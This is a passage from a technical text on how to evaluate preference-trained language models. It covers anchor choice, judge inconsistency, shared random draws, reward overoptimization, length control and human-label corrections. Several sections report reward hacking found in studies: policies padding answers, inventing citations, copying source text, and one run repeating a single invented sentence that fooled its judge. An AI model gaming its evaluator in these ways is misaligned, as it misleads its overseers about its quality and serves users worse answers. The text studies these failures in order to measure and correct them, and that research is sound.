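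Changing the anchor also moved agreement with a human leaderboard by roughly 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the judge, while changing the judge moved it by 0.18. These ranges cover 22 anchors but only five judges, so they don't establish that the anchor matters more. The anchor's effect is still large, and most papers choose the anchor by default.

The problem with o3 is that it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models both lose to the anchor, the result says little about which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define an anchor's informativeness as

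I = the share of all combinations of a prompt and two models in which the two models get different verdicts against the anchor.

The judges used five verdicts: clear win, slight win, tie, slight loss and clear loss. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranged from 45 percent with o3 as the anchor opponent to 61 percent with o3 Mini. Anchors with higher informativeness tended to produce rankings that agreed better with the reference ranking.

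An ordinary win rate captures less information from the same data because it treats slight and clear losses alike. It cannot separate any two models on the 500 prompts where every model lost to o3, so o3's informativeness would be at most about a third. If a share p of models beat the anchor on a prompt and there are no ties, about 2p(1 − p) of model pairs get different results. This share is highest, at half, when half the models beat the anchor, and falls to 9.5 percent when p is 0.95.

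### From informativeness to sample size

Informativeness determines how many prompts a test needs. Suppose one method does better than another on 55 percent of the prompts that separate them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive in a one-sided test, a researcher needs

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

informative comparisons. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. Dividing n by the informativeness gives the total number of prompts:

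| Share won by the better method | Informative comparisons | Total at 61% informativeness | Total at 45% informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, too few to detect the 55 percent advantage reliably, even with the most informative anchor. At the average informativeness of 54 percent, a test that uses the strength of each verdict needs about 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for a simpler test that ignores it.

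The weak anchor from the earlier example requires far more prompts. If two methods each lose to it on 5 percent of prompts, their results can differ on at most 10 percent of prompts, so collecting 617 informative comparisons takes at least 6,170 prompts, compared with 617 for a direct comparison with no ties.

When a new training method has an obvious existing rival, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. With three models, comparing every pair takes three comparisons, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. For a longer leaderboard, they recommend choosing a mid-ranked anchor and doing a trial run to check how informative it is. Estimates from only ten prompts correlated above 0.86 with the full results. Which models are mid-ranked depends on the others in the test, so an anchor that worked well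 last year may be too weak now.

An anchor is rarely necessary with a scalar reward model. A judge that reads two answers together has to run again for every pair, but a reward model scores each answer once. For 22 models and 750 prompts, 16,500 scores are enough to calculate all 173,250 pairwise results. A paper that has these scores but reports only win rates against the starting model omits the direct comparison without saving any evaluation work.

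### Judges that contradict themselves

Using an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With B as the anchor, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C, although the judge prefers C in a direct comparison.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such contradictions on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments violated transitivity on 4 percent of prompts when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5 percent when they were close. Judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, violated it on 21 to 23 percent of prompts in every case. Much of this came from position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer comes first or second. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of the answers affected at least one verdict on more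 than 96 percent of prompts. Some violations remained even where order made no difference.

These contradictions mostly averaged out. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, the 20 models' overall win rates contained no cycles, but smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's overall, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, so Bradley-Terry predicts the same rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72 percent.

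Rankings still depended heavily on the anchor. On average, only 61 percent of models kept the same position when the anchor changed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to non-transitivity, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Sampling noise can swap closely matched models, and a different anchor can change the order even when every preference fits Bradley-Terry, as with the steady and uneven policies.

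Later studies also found few outright cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare the coherence of summaries from eight systems. Only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples formed a cycle, but 33 to 50 percent of documents had at least one. The share of documents is much higher because eight systems form 56 triples per document, so even a rate of 0.8 percent averages about one cycle for every two documents. Removing the cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

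In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found no strict cycles in the triples they checked, using six judges and two sets of human-rated texts. The usual violation of transitivity was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C, which is reasonable if the judge can't detect small differences. Gemma-3-4B, a small judge, gave the same verdict on only 22 percent of pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The two judges' final rankings still agreed with the human ranking almost equally well, because both did well enough on pairs with large differences.

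That is reassuring for a leaderboard with a wide range of models, but less so for a comparison of two training methods applied to the same starting model, because the two resulting models often give answers that are close in quality. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more in such cases.

### What a round-robin tournament repairs

In a round-robin tournament, every model is compared with every other, and a Bradley-Terry fit to the results gives each model one overall score, so no single opponent decides the ranking. Xu and colleagues found that this raised Kendall's tau with a human leaderboard from 0.821 to 0.863, with both scores corrected for answer length. With 20 models, that means about 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17, a modest gain that requires many more comparisons. They also tested a version that matches a new model with opponents near its current estimated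 level. It did almost as well with about log₂(M) opponents for a leaderboard of M models.

A tournament puts the models in a single order even when their direct results form a cycle, so some of those results will contradict the ranking. The scores also depend on which models take part, since adding several that happen to do badly against A will raise A's score. Similarly, Munos and colleagues prove that when preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting reward model changes with the mix of answers used to train it. Anyone choosing between two methods should therefore look at their direct result as well as their tournament scores.

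### Cycles from fixed scores

A scalar reward model gives each answer one fixed score, so it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A among three answers to the same prompt. It also scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias. The rates of contradiction found in language-model judges therefore do not carry over. But win rates between whole policies can still form a cycle, as Munos and colleagues show with numbers borrowed from a puzzle about dice. Here they are as reward scores on three prompts:

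| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Across three prompts, policy A scores higher than policy B on prompts 1 and 3, B scores higher than policy C on prompts 2 and 3, and C scores higher than A on prompts 1 and 2. Each of these is a hard win rate of 67 percent. With B as the anchor, A wins 67 percent and C wins 33 percent, yet C beats A in the direct comparison.

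Soft scoring narrows the margins in the cycle but doesn't remove the cycle. Each policy beats the next by 1 point on two prompts and loses by 2 on the third, so its soft win rate is (0.731 + 0.731 + 0.119) / 3, or 53 percent. Average reward can't produce a cycle because it gives each policy a single number, and here all three policies tie.

The same cycle can occur with a single prompt. If each policy's response is equally likely to receive any of its three scores, A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, and B beats C and C beats A just as often.

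### Sharing the random draws

The dice example also shows that a win rate depends on how a test pairs the two policies' random answers. A beats B 56 percent of the time if the two rolls are independent, but 67 percent if both dice always land on the same column of the table.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It often chooses the next token by adding a random number to each candidate's log probability and taking the candidate with the highest total. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers, so two identical models write identical answers. Coupling does not change either model's distribution of answers.

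Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The baseline gives the good answer 60 percent of the time and the new policy 70 percent.

| Random draws | New policy wins | Baseline wins | Tie | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28% | 18% | 54% | 55% |
| Shared | 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% |

With shared draws, the baseline never wins, because any draw that gives it the good answer also gives the new policy one. The win rate stays at 55 percent if ties count as half a win, but rises from 61 to 100 percent if the researcher drops the ties.

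Corvelo Benz and colleagues give no credit for ties, which affects one of their main results. In their example, three models give the good answer to one prompt with probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, and to another with probabilities of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.89. The third model ranks first with independent draws, but the first model ranks first with shared draws. If ties count as half a win, the first model ranks first in both cases. This rule does not fix every comparison, since the win rate in the dice example still changes even though there are no ties.

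The experiment used six Llama models, including three compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged their answers to 500 questions. Coupling, which makes the models share random draws, raised the number of ties between the 8-bit version and the three models most like it by 24, 11 and 15 percent. The 8-bit version's average win rate fell from 38.3 to 35.6 percent, and the original 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 38.6 to 36.7 percent. As a result, the original was ahead with shared draws, whereas the two were statistically indistinguishable with independent draws. Coupling made almost no difference for the much smaller 1-billion-parameter model.

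For average reward, coupling leaves the expected difference between two policies unchanged and reduces its variance by twice the covariance between their scores. It therefore helps whenever the two policies tend to score well on the same draws. On multiple-choice questions, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent for similar models. The reduction in samples shrinks as training makes the policies less similar. Coupling also requires a shared vocabulary, which two policies trained from the same starting model normally have.

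Independent draws match deployment better if the aim is to estimate how often a user would prefer the new policy's answer to the baseline's. Shared draws are better for detecting a small difference in average reward on a limited budget. Papers should state which scheme they used, because shared draws can produce many more ties between the same two models.

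## When the reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on

A reward model learns from answers that raters compared, usually ones that the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model wrote before preference optimization. Training may then lead both policies to write answers unlike any the raters saw, and one policy may get the higher win rate only because the reward model's errors favor it. Researchers use "reward overoptimization" for the growing gap between a policy's reward and its real quality, and "reward hacking" when the policy exploits a specific flaw.

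### How a score can rise while quality falls

Suppose an SFT model's answers run from 50 to 150 words, and the ideal length is 200. Raters usually prefer the longer of two answers, because the short ones leave things out. A simple reward model fits a straight line to their choices. With invented numbers:

| Length in words | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
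| 150 | 3.75 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 7.0 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 9.0 |

The reward model ranks every pair of the SFT model's answers correctly, so testing it on held-out pairs from the same source would reveal no errors. Reinforcement learning starts with answers of around 100 words and makes them longer. Score and quality both rise until 200 words. Between 200 and 400 words, the score rises another 4 points while quality drops from 4 to 0. A policy that writes 300 words is exactly as good as one that writes 100, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it will win 98 percent of comparisons against the 100-word policy.

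The usual brake is the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. It measures drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. An unchanged policy has a KL of zero. At a KL of 200 on answers of 256 tokens, the policy gives each token a little over twice the probability that the SFT model gave it, on a geometric average. The penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reward model has seen, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

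In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to avoid buying human ratings at every step. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and tracked both scores as policies drifted from their starting point. The gold score is the truth by definition here, so any gap between the two scores is an error in the smaller model. More preference data and larger reward models both reduced overoptimization, while policy size did not change the shape of the curve. Several of the experiments below use the same design.

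### Reweighting the old comparisons

More comparisons of the SFT model's answers may not solve the problem. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume that no reward model of practical size can reproduce human preferences everywhere. Training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data, and a different policy's answers would need a different approximation. In the example above, adding more comparisons of answers between 50 and 150 words long would not turn the straight line into a curve, however many were added.

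Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but to multiply each pair's loss by a weight:

w = (π_now(y | x) × π_now(y′ | x)) / (π_SFT(y | x) × π_SFT(y′ | x)).

If the current policy writes one answer three times as often as the SFT model did and the other half as often, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. On average, the weighted loss over the old pairs equals the ordinary loss over pairs that the current policy would write, so the reward model becomes more accurate on the answers the policy now writes. This needs no new answers or labels. However, the weighted loss becomes noisy once the policy has drifted far, because a handful of pairs can end up with most of the weight. In practice, no weighting can train the reward model on a kind of answer that the old data do not contain.

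In the main experiment, policies summarized online posts, and Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, served as the true judge. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the learned reward model after every 100,000 training samples. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, the win rate against reference summaries was 17.8 percent after SFT, 62.9 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and 73.6 percent after three stages of their method. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six combinations of model and dataset. When a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, replaced Skywork as both the source of preferences and the evaluator, the method's win rate was 70.4 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning.

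It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the reweighting. The method also changes the drift penalty, which after each stage measures distance from the previous stage's policy instead of from the SFT model. In an ablation with one run per variant, that change alone raised PPO from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7. About two-thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues also raise each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 22,000 into 1.01. Weights so close to 1 can hardly alter what the reward model learns. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the variation between runs, since PPO's three runs in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

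### Collecting new comparisons

The more expensive remedy is to gather fresh preferences on the current policy's answers and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. In each round, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained on that smaller reward model for 6,000 steps. They scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

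In the first round, the true score collapsed once the KL passed about 200 and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive true score even at high KL. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one alone, although combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.

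Restarting each round from the SFT model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round started with the exploits they had already learned, and the worst of them never recovered. Gains shrank after the third round, and every design Wolf and colleagues tried still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

A win rate describes one moment in training, so if two methods have passed their peaks by different amounts, their order can depend on when the researcher stops. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose, peaked and then fell as the policy drifted. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested. DPO had the higher win rate at the same small KL, so an early test would have favored it, but a later test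 might have favored reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning run also shows that quality doesn't always fall as reward rises, and that an imperfect reward model may only slow the improvement.

Developers of large models still run into the full collapse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open-weight language model that was trained with several successive recipes. On a held-out arena of model comparisons, the first recipe's score peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. A second recipe levelled off early, and only the final recipe kept improving throughout training.

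### An experiment with a known right answer

To measure how much using a learned reward model worsens results, a researcher needs to know which answers are really better. In their comparison of preference-optimization methods, Sun and colleagues treated the scores of a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth. An answer that it scores higher is better by definition, so its biases do not matter.

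They first fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 answers written by a larger model. For 120,000 other prompts, they sampled several answers from the fine-tuned model and had the true judge score them. Each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring answer and another chosen at random.

Offline methods such as DPO learn only from those fixed pairs. Online methods write new answers throughout training, and something has to score them. In one version of the experiment the true judge did this. In the other, a reward model trained on the fixed pairs took its place, which is closer to real practice, where people label a dataset once and a reward model has to imitate them afterwards. Everyone's final answers then went back to the true judge. These are the win rates against the SFT model on 1,024 test prompts, with the online version of RPO, the paper's own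 method:

| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online RPO, scored by the true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RPO, scored by the learned copy | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The last two rows use the same algorithm, prompts and starting model. Replacing the true judge with the copy lowered the win rate by 21 points for the 8B model and 33 for the 70B model. Training on the copy achieved 19 percent of the average-reward improvement that the true judge made possible for the 8B model, and 8 percent for the 70B model. With a second online algorithm, the copy lowered the win rate from 77.9 to 57.3 percent for the 8B model and from 78.5 to 52.6 percent for the 70B model. On a separate set of prompts from AlpacaEval, online RPO dropped 19 points for the 8B model and 33 for the 70B model. The 70B figures come from single runs, so they are weak evidence that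 the drop is greater for larger policies.

During training on the copy, the copy's reward kept rising while the true judge's reward fell. Sun and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by the true judge's scores on separate validation prompts. A researcher who could see only the copy's scores could not have done this and would have kept training, so 57.3 percent is probably higher than the method would achieve in ordinary use.

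Whether online training beats offline training in the experiment also depends on the scorer. For the 8B model, online RPO beats DPO by 8 points when the true judge scores its answers and trails it by 13 when the copy does. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend online training when a strong reward model or an automatic checker is available, and repeated offline training when enough new human labels can be collected.

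### The advantage of training on the evaluator

In that experiment, the 78.6 percent scored by the method trained on the true judge was fair, because the goal was to match the true judge's preferences. In practice, the goal is usually to match human preferences, which the reward model that scores the test only approximates. A method trained on that same reward model then has an unfair advantage over one trained on human choices or on a different reward model.

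Part of the advantage is information. DPO sees the evaluator's opinion, at most, on a fixed set of answers from the SFT model. An online method can consult the evaluator about each new kind of answer it tries, so it learns what the evaluator prefers in regions that the fixed pairs never covered. The rest of the advantage comes from the evaluator's mistakes. Write the evaluator's score as

score = quality + error.

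Training on the evaluator's score raises both quality and the evaluator's error, because the score combines them. Training on a different reward model with unrelated errors raises quality and that model's error, but the increase in that model's error doesn't raise the evaluator's score.

Suppose method A samples 16 answers and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest, while method B samples 16 from the same model and keeps the one that a second reward model scores highest. Each score is the sum of quality and the reward model's error. Quality and the two models' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts method A's answers 2.50 points above average. Half of that is quality and half is error. Method B's answers are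 also 1.25 points above average in quality, but the evaluator scores them only 1.25 points above average. With hard scoring, method A wins about 80 percent of the time, although its win rate would be 50 percent with a perfect evaluator.

Real reward models often share training data and therefore errors, which would bring the figure closer to 50 percent. Reinforcement learning would move it further from 50 percent because it optimizes much harder than best-of-16. If both methods train on the evaluator, neither has this built-in advantage, but the one that exploits the evaluator's errors faster can still win without producing better answers.

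### Length, citations and copying

The reward-model errors that policies exploit often involve simple features of the text. The best-known example is length, since reward models and language-model judges tend to favor longer answers. To offset this bias in their reward model, Beam's developers subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. A policy can also exploit headings, bold type and bulleted lists, which make an answer look organized even if the content is no better.

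Citations can have the same effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) trained a simple preference model on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 family. Half the answers came from versions that had been through post-training, which includes SFT and preference optimization. On 3,600 pairs from an unrelated family, OLMo 2, the preference model favored the post-trained answer about 86 percent of the time. Comparing pairs with similar numbers of citations showed that this preference was almost entirely for a larger number of citations, and hardly at all for citations that looked more plausible. A model trained on such a signal could raise its reward by inventing references.

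Answers that exploit the reward are sometimes shorter. Retrieval-based generators answer questions from passages that a search system finds, and developers want the answers to stick to those passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator with a reward for sticking to the passages. The reward rose to 98.9, close to its maximum, while the share of copied text nearly doubled and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact match, which checks answers against known correct ones, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Copying can earn a high reward because a copied sentence agrees with its source even when it does not answer the question.

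Two penalties limited copying but made the answers worse in other ways. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier and refusals increased. A penalty for copying reduced copying, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5 percent of questions, and much of what it did write was vacuous. DPO increased copying even when the two answers in each training pair had copied nearly equal amounts, so balancing a feature within the training pairs does not guarantee that training will leave it unchanged. The reward here measured how well the passages supported an answer and was not a scalar model of human preference, but with either kind of reward, a nearly perfect score on the trained objective can accompany a large loss on the real one.

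### What length control can remove

Statistical length control tries to estimate what the win rate would have been if both policies had written answers of equal length. A simple version fits this model to the evaluator's verdicts:

P(new answer wins) = sigmoid(a + b × (new length − baseline length)).

The coefficient b measures how strongly a longer answer is associated with winning, and sigmoid(a) is the estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.4 per 100 words, and the new policy's answers are all 150 words longer. The raw win rate is sigmoid(0.8), or 69 percent, and the length-controlled win rate is sigmoid(0.2), or 55 percent. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval uses a more elaborate model of the same kind.

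The fit works only if the length difference varies across prompts. If the new policy's answers are always about 150 words longer, as in this example, the data determine only the sum a + 0.6, not its two parts, and the win rate at equal length is a guess based on the shape of the formula. Even with enough variation, the regression does not separate padding from useful content. An answer may be longer because it includes a safety warning that the baseline left out, and length control then removes some of the credit for the warning as well as for the extra words.

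The correction also removes only the effects of features the researcher measured. Counts of list items, headings or citations can go into the same formula, but a confident tone or a misleading argument is harder to quantify. And a correction for length favors a policy that has learned to write 14-word answers, because it raises their scores to compensate for their being short.

### A second evaluator

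Since a policy exploits the errors of the reward model it was trained against, one check is to repeat the test with an evaluator trained on separate data. In the calculation above, a third reward model with independent errors would score methods A and B equally.

*AERO* (2026) uses the same Skywork reward model to label preferences for training and to pick the winners in its main evaluation. It therefore checks its ranking of four methods against their ranking on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where GPT-4-Turbo is the judge and also supplies the opponent's answers. The two rankings were positively correlated in all nine comparisons, which cover three models at three stages of training.

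That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Two unrelated rankings of four methods have a positive rank correlation in 11 of 24 cases. Nine independent positive correlations would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, but these nine are not independent, because the three stages come from the same training runs. If each model counts only once, all the correlations would be positive by chance about 10 percent of the time. Agreement on the order also doesn't show whether Skywork's scores overstate the size of the gains.

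A second evaluator can also overturn a result. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a language-model judge graded two models on 30 questions that the supplied documents answered only in part. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, it scored its own answers 0.10 higher than the other model's, a fragile result because the 95 percent interval, 0.01 to 0.19, barely excluded zero. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08. Sonnet, the stronger judge, found many more unsupported claims in both models' answers, so Haiku had probably been too lenient with both models rather than biased toward its own answers.

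Errors that all evaluators share are the harder problem, because they carry over best to new prompts and changing the judge is least likely to catch them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of four language-model judges and tracked the wrong answers that the judges rewarded. When only one judge rewarded a wrong answer, the effect on new questions was 9 percent as strong as on the training questions. When every judge rewarded it, the effect was 26 percent as strong.

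In an extreme case, a model trained without a drift penalty learned a very general exploit. It answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted it. This happened in one of three runs. The judges were language models, but scalar reward models trained on the same public preference data are also likely to miss the same flaws as one another.

### Checkable outcomes

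When a program can check answers, as in mathematics or coding, researchers can compare the reward with the truth throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a language-model judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A small Qwen model wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps, and the researchers compared each reward with an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. Answers grew longer, but the added length did not increase the reward.

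This test is better than accuracy on a fixed benchmark because it uses the policy's own answers as they change, where overoptimization would appear. A comparison of two methods should measure the gap between reward and truth separately for each policy. A gap of −0.05 for both cancels out, but a gap of −0.05 for one and +0.10 for the other would bias the difference in average reward by 0.15 in favor of the second.

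Most prompts in preference tests have no answer key. A policy that behaves well on mathematics problems may still flatter users or pad essays, so finding no problem on checkable prompts is limited evidence about the others. An answer key also covers only what it was designed to check. For example, it can confirm that a final number is right without showing whether a reader could follow the explanation.

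### Correcting the win rate with human labels

When human preference is the goal, the most direct remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the test prompts and use their verdicts to correct the automatic win rate. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Let H be the human result on a prompt and J the evaluator's, each counted as 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. People judge n prompts, and the evaluator judges those and N more. The corrected win rate is

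W = (average H on the n prompts) + λ × (average J on the N prompts − average J on the n prompts).

With λ set to 1, this is the evaluator's win rate on the large set minus its average overestimate on the small one. Suppose the evaluator puts the new policy's win rate at 64 percent on 5,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, the evaluator puts it at 65 percent and people put it at 58 percent. The evaluator's figure is 7 points too high on those 400 prompts, so the corrected win rate is 64 − 7 = 57 percent.

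Setting λ to 1 is not always wise. If the evaluator and the human raters agree on 75 percent of the prompts, with no ties, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.6 points. Ignoring the evaluator and using the 400 human verdicts alone gives 2.5. The best value is

λ = Cov(H, J) / (Var(J) × (1 + n/N)),

which the researcher can estimate from the labelled prompts. Here it is 0.46. The win rate becomes 57.5 percent and the standard error falls to 2.2 points, as good as about 510 human verdicts without an evaluator. If the evaluator agreed with people on 90 percent of prompts, the best λ would be 0.77 and the 400 verdicts would be worth about 980. A mediocre evaluator thus saves surprisingly little human work, however many prompts it scores.

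The same formula works when J is a reward model's soft win probability, and it cancels the reward model's bias even if the cause of that bias is unknown. The result still estimates what the raters prefer, so if they also favor length or confident formatting, the correction will not remove that preference.

Beam's developers checked their evaluation against human raters. Their arena predicted a 56.5 percent win rate over a rival model, GLM 5.2, and the win rate from human ratings was 56.3 percent. This match is good evidence about that pair of models, but the evaluator's error depends on the answers it scores, so the labelled sample must come from the same two policies as the test. An error measured on an earlier policy can't safely be used to correct the win rate of a new one, because the new policy may have learned to exploit a flaw in the evaluator that the earlier policy never encountered.

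## Better target answers or a closer match to deployment

If a new method provides better target answers and also trains the model under conditions closer to deployment, its win rate combines both effects, even if the evaluator is perfect. Separating them requires four models, one for each combination of method (old or new) and training conditions (old or deployment). The same evaluator then scores all four models' answers to the same deployment prompts.

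### Four models on the same prompts

Suppose a reward model gives the four models these average scores:

| | Old conditions | Deployment conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| New method | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The usual comparison uses two opposite corners of this table, the new method under deployment conditions and the old method under old conditions. The difference between them is the total effect:

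total effect = 7.5 − 6.0 = 1.5.

The matched baseline, which is the old method trained under deployment conditions, divides this into two parts:

mismatch correction = 7.2 − 6.0 = 1.2

gain in target quality = 7.5 − 7.2 = 0.3.

The matched baseline achieved four-fifths of the improvement without the new method. If each model's scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the new model's hard win rate is 86 percent against the original baseline but only 58 percent against the matched one. Soft scoring, which treats the rewards as log odds, gives 75 and 55 percent.

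The split depends on what the researcher counts as a condition. Any unmatched difference is credited to the method, and it can be large. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) re-examined several methods that mix imitation with reinforcement learning. Software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines that two of them, LUFFY and ReLIFT, had beaten. With the bugs fixed, SFT alone averaged 52.2 on mathematics benchmarks, ahead of LUFFY's 46.3 and ReLIFT's 48.8. A third method had beaten an SFT baseline whose settings were poorly chosen, and better settings raised that baseline by 5.5 points.

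Stopping the baseline's training too early can similarly distort the comparison. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when models train on long worked solutions, their performance outside the training domain may fall before it recovers and surpasses the starting model's. Almost any new method would look good against a matched baseline stopped during that dip.

Even with every condition matched, the 0.3 depends on both the answers a method aims for and how close training gets to them. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, described earlier, optimization success predicted win rates better than the choice of target did. A method that wins because it is easier to optimize is still the better method to use, but its win is not evidence for the theory behind its target.

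### The order of the two changes

The split above changes the conditions first and the method second. If we change the method first instead, the new method adds 6.4 − 6.0 = 0.4 and matching adds 7.5 − 6.4 = 1.1. Both splits add up to 1.5, so we can't choose between them on arithmetic alone.

They differ because of an interaction between the two changes:

interaction = 7.5 − 7.2 − 6.4 + 6.0 = −0.1.

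Matching alone adds 1.2 and the new method alone adds 0.4, so together they would add 1.6 if they worked independently. They add only 1.5. The first split subtracts the missing 0.1 from the gain credited to the method, and the second subtracts it from the gain credited to matching.

A negative interaction can arise when the new method handles unfamiliar prompts better, because that advantage shrinks once training covers them. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical example, a simplified model in which SFT and reinforcement learning both do well on problems like those in training, and SFT also generalizes to new prompts if the answers those prompts need were common enough in its data. Saturation can also make the interaction negative, since a model that already scores 7.2 may have less room to improve than one that scores 6.0. A positive interaction would mean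 that the new method works best with matched data.

An interaction of −0.1 could also be noise. With 1,000 test prompts and the independent scores assumed above, its standard error is 0.063, before counting variation between training runs.

Economists have met the same ambiguity since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a way to split wage gaps between groups. One part comes from differences in workers' characteristics, such as education, and the other from differences in pay for the same characteristics. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) writes the split with a reference weight w, which sets whose pay rates to use when valuing the difference in characteristics. Applied to the four models, the same algebra gives

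mismatch correction = 1.2 − 0.1w and gain in target quality = 0.3 + 0.1w.

Setting w to 0 or 1 gives the two splits above. Setting it to ½ averages them, for 1.15 and 0.35.

A third option is to leave the interaction as a separate term, which Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends when it is not negligible. She compares it to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to assign all the pleasure to whichever ingredient went in last. In her data on marriage in Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of changing preferences on the share of couples with equal education was negative when she kept the interaction separate and positive when she added the interaction to it.

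The order is less arbitrary than it looks in the algebra when the goal is to choose a training method. A developer who can train under deployment conditions will do so with either method, so the relevant gain is 0.3. The relevant gain is 0.4 for a team that can only use its old data. Publishing all four averages lets readers calculate the difference that applies to them.

### Why win-rate points do not add up

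It is tempting to split the win rate itself, but its points above 50 percent do not add. In the example, the hard win rates for single changes are:

| Change | Reward gain | Win rate | Points above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the old method | 1.2 | 80.2% | 30.2 |
| Then switch method | 0.3 | 58.4% | 8.4 |
| Switch method under old conditions | 0.4 | 61.1% | 11.1 |
| Then match the new method | 1.1 | 78.2% | 28.2 |
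| Both changes at once | 1.5 | 85.6% | 35.6 |

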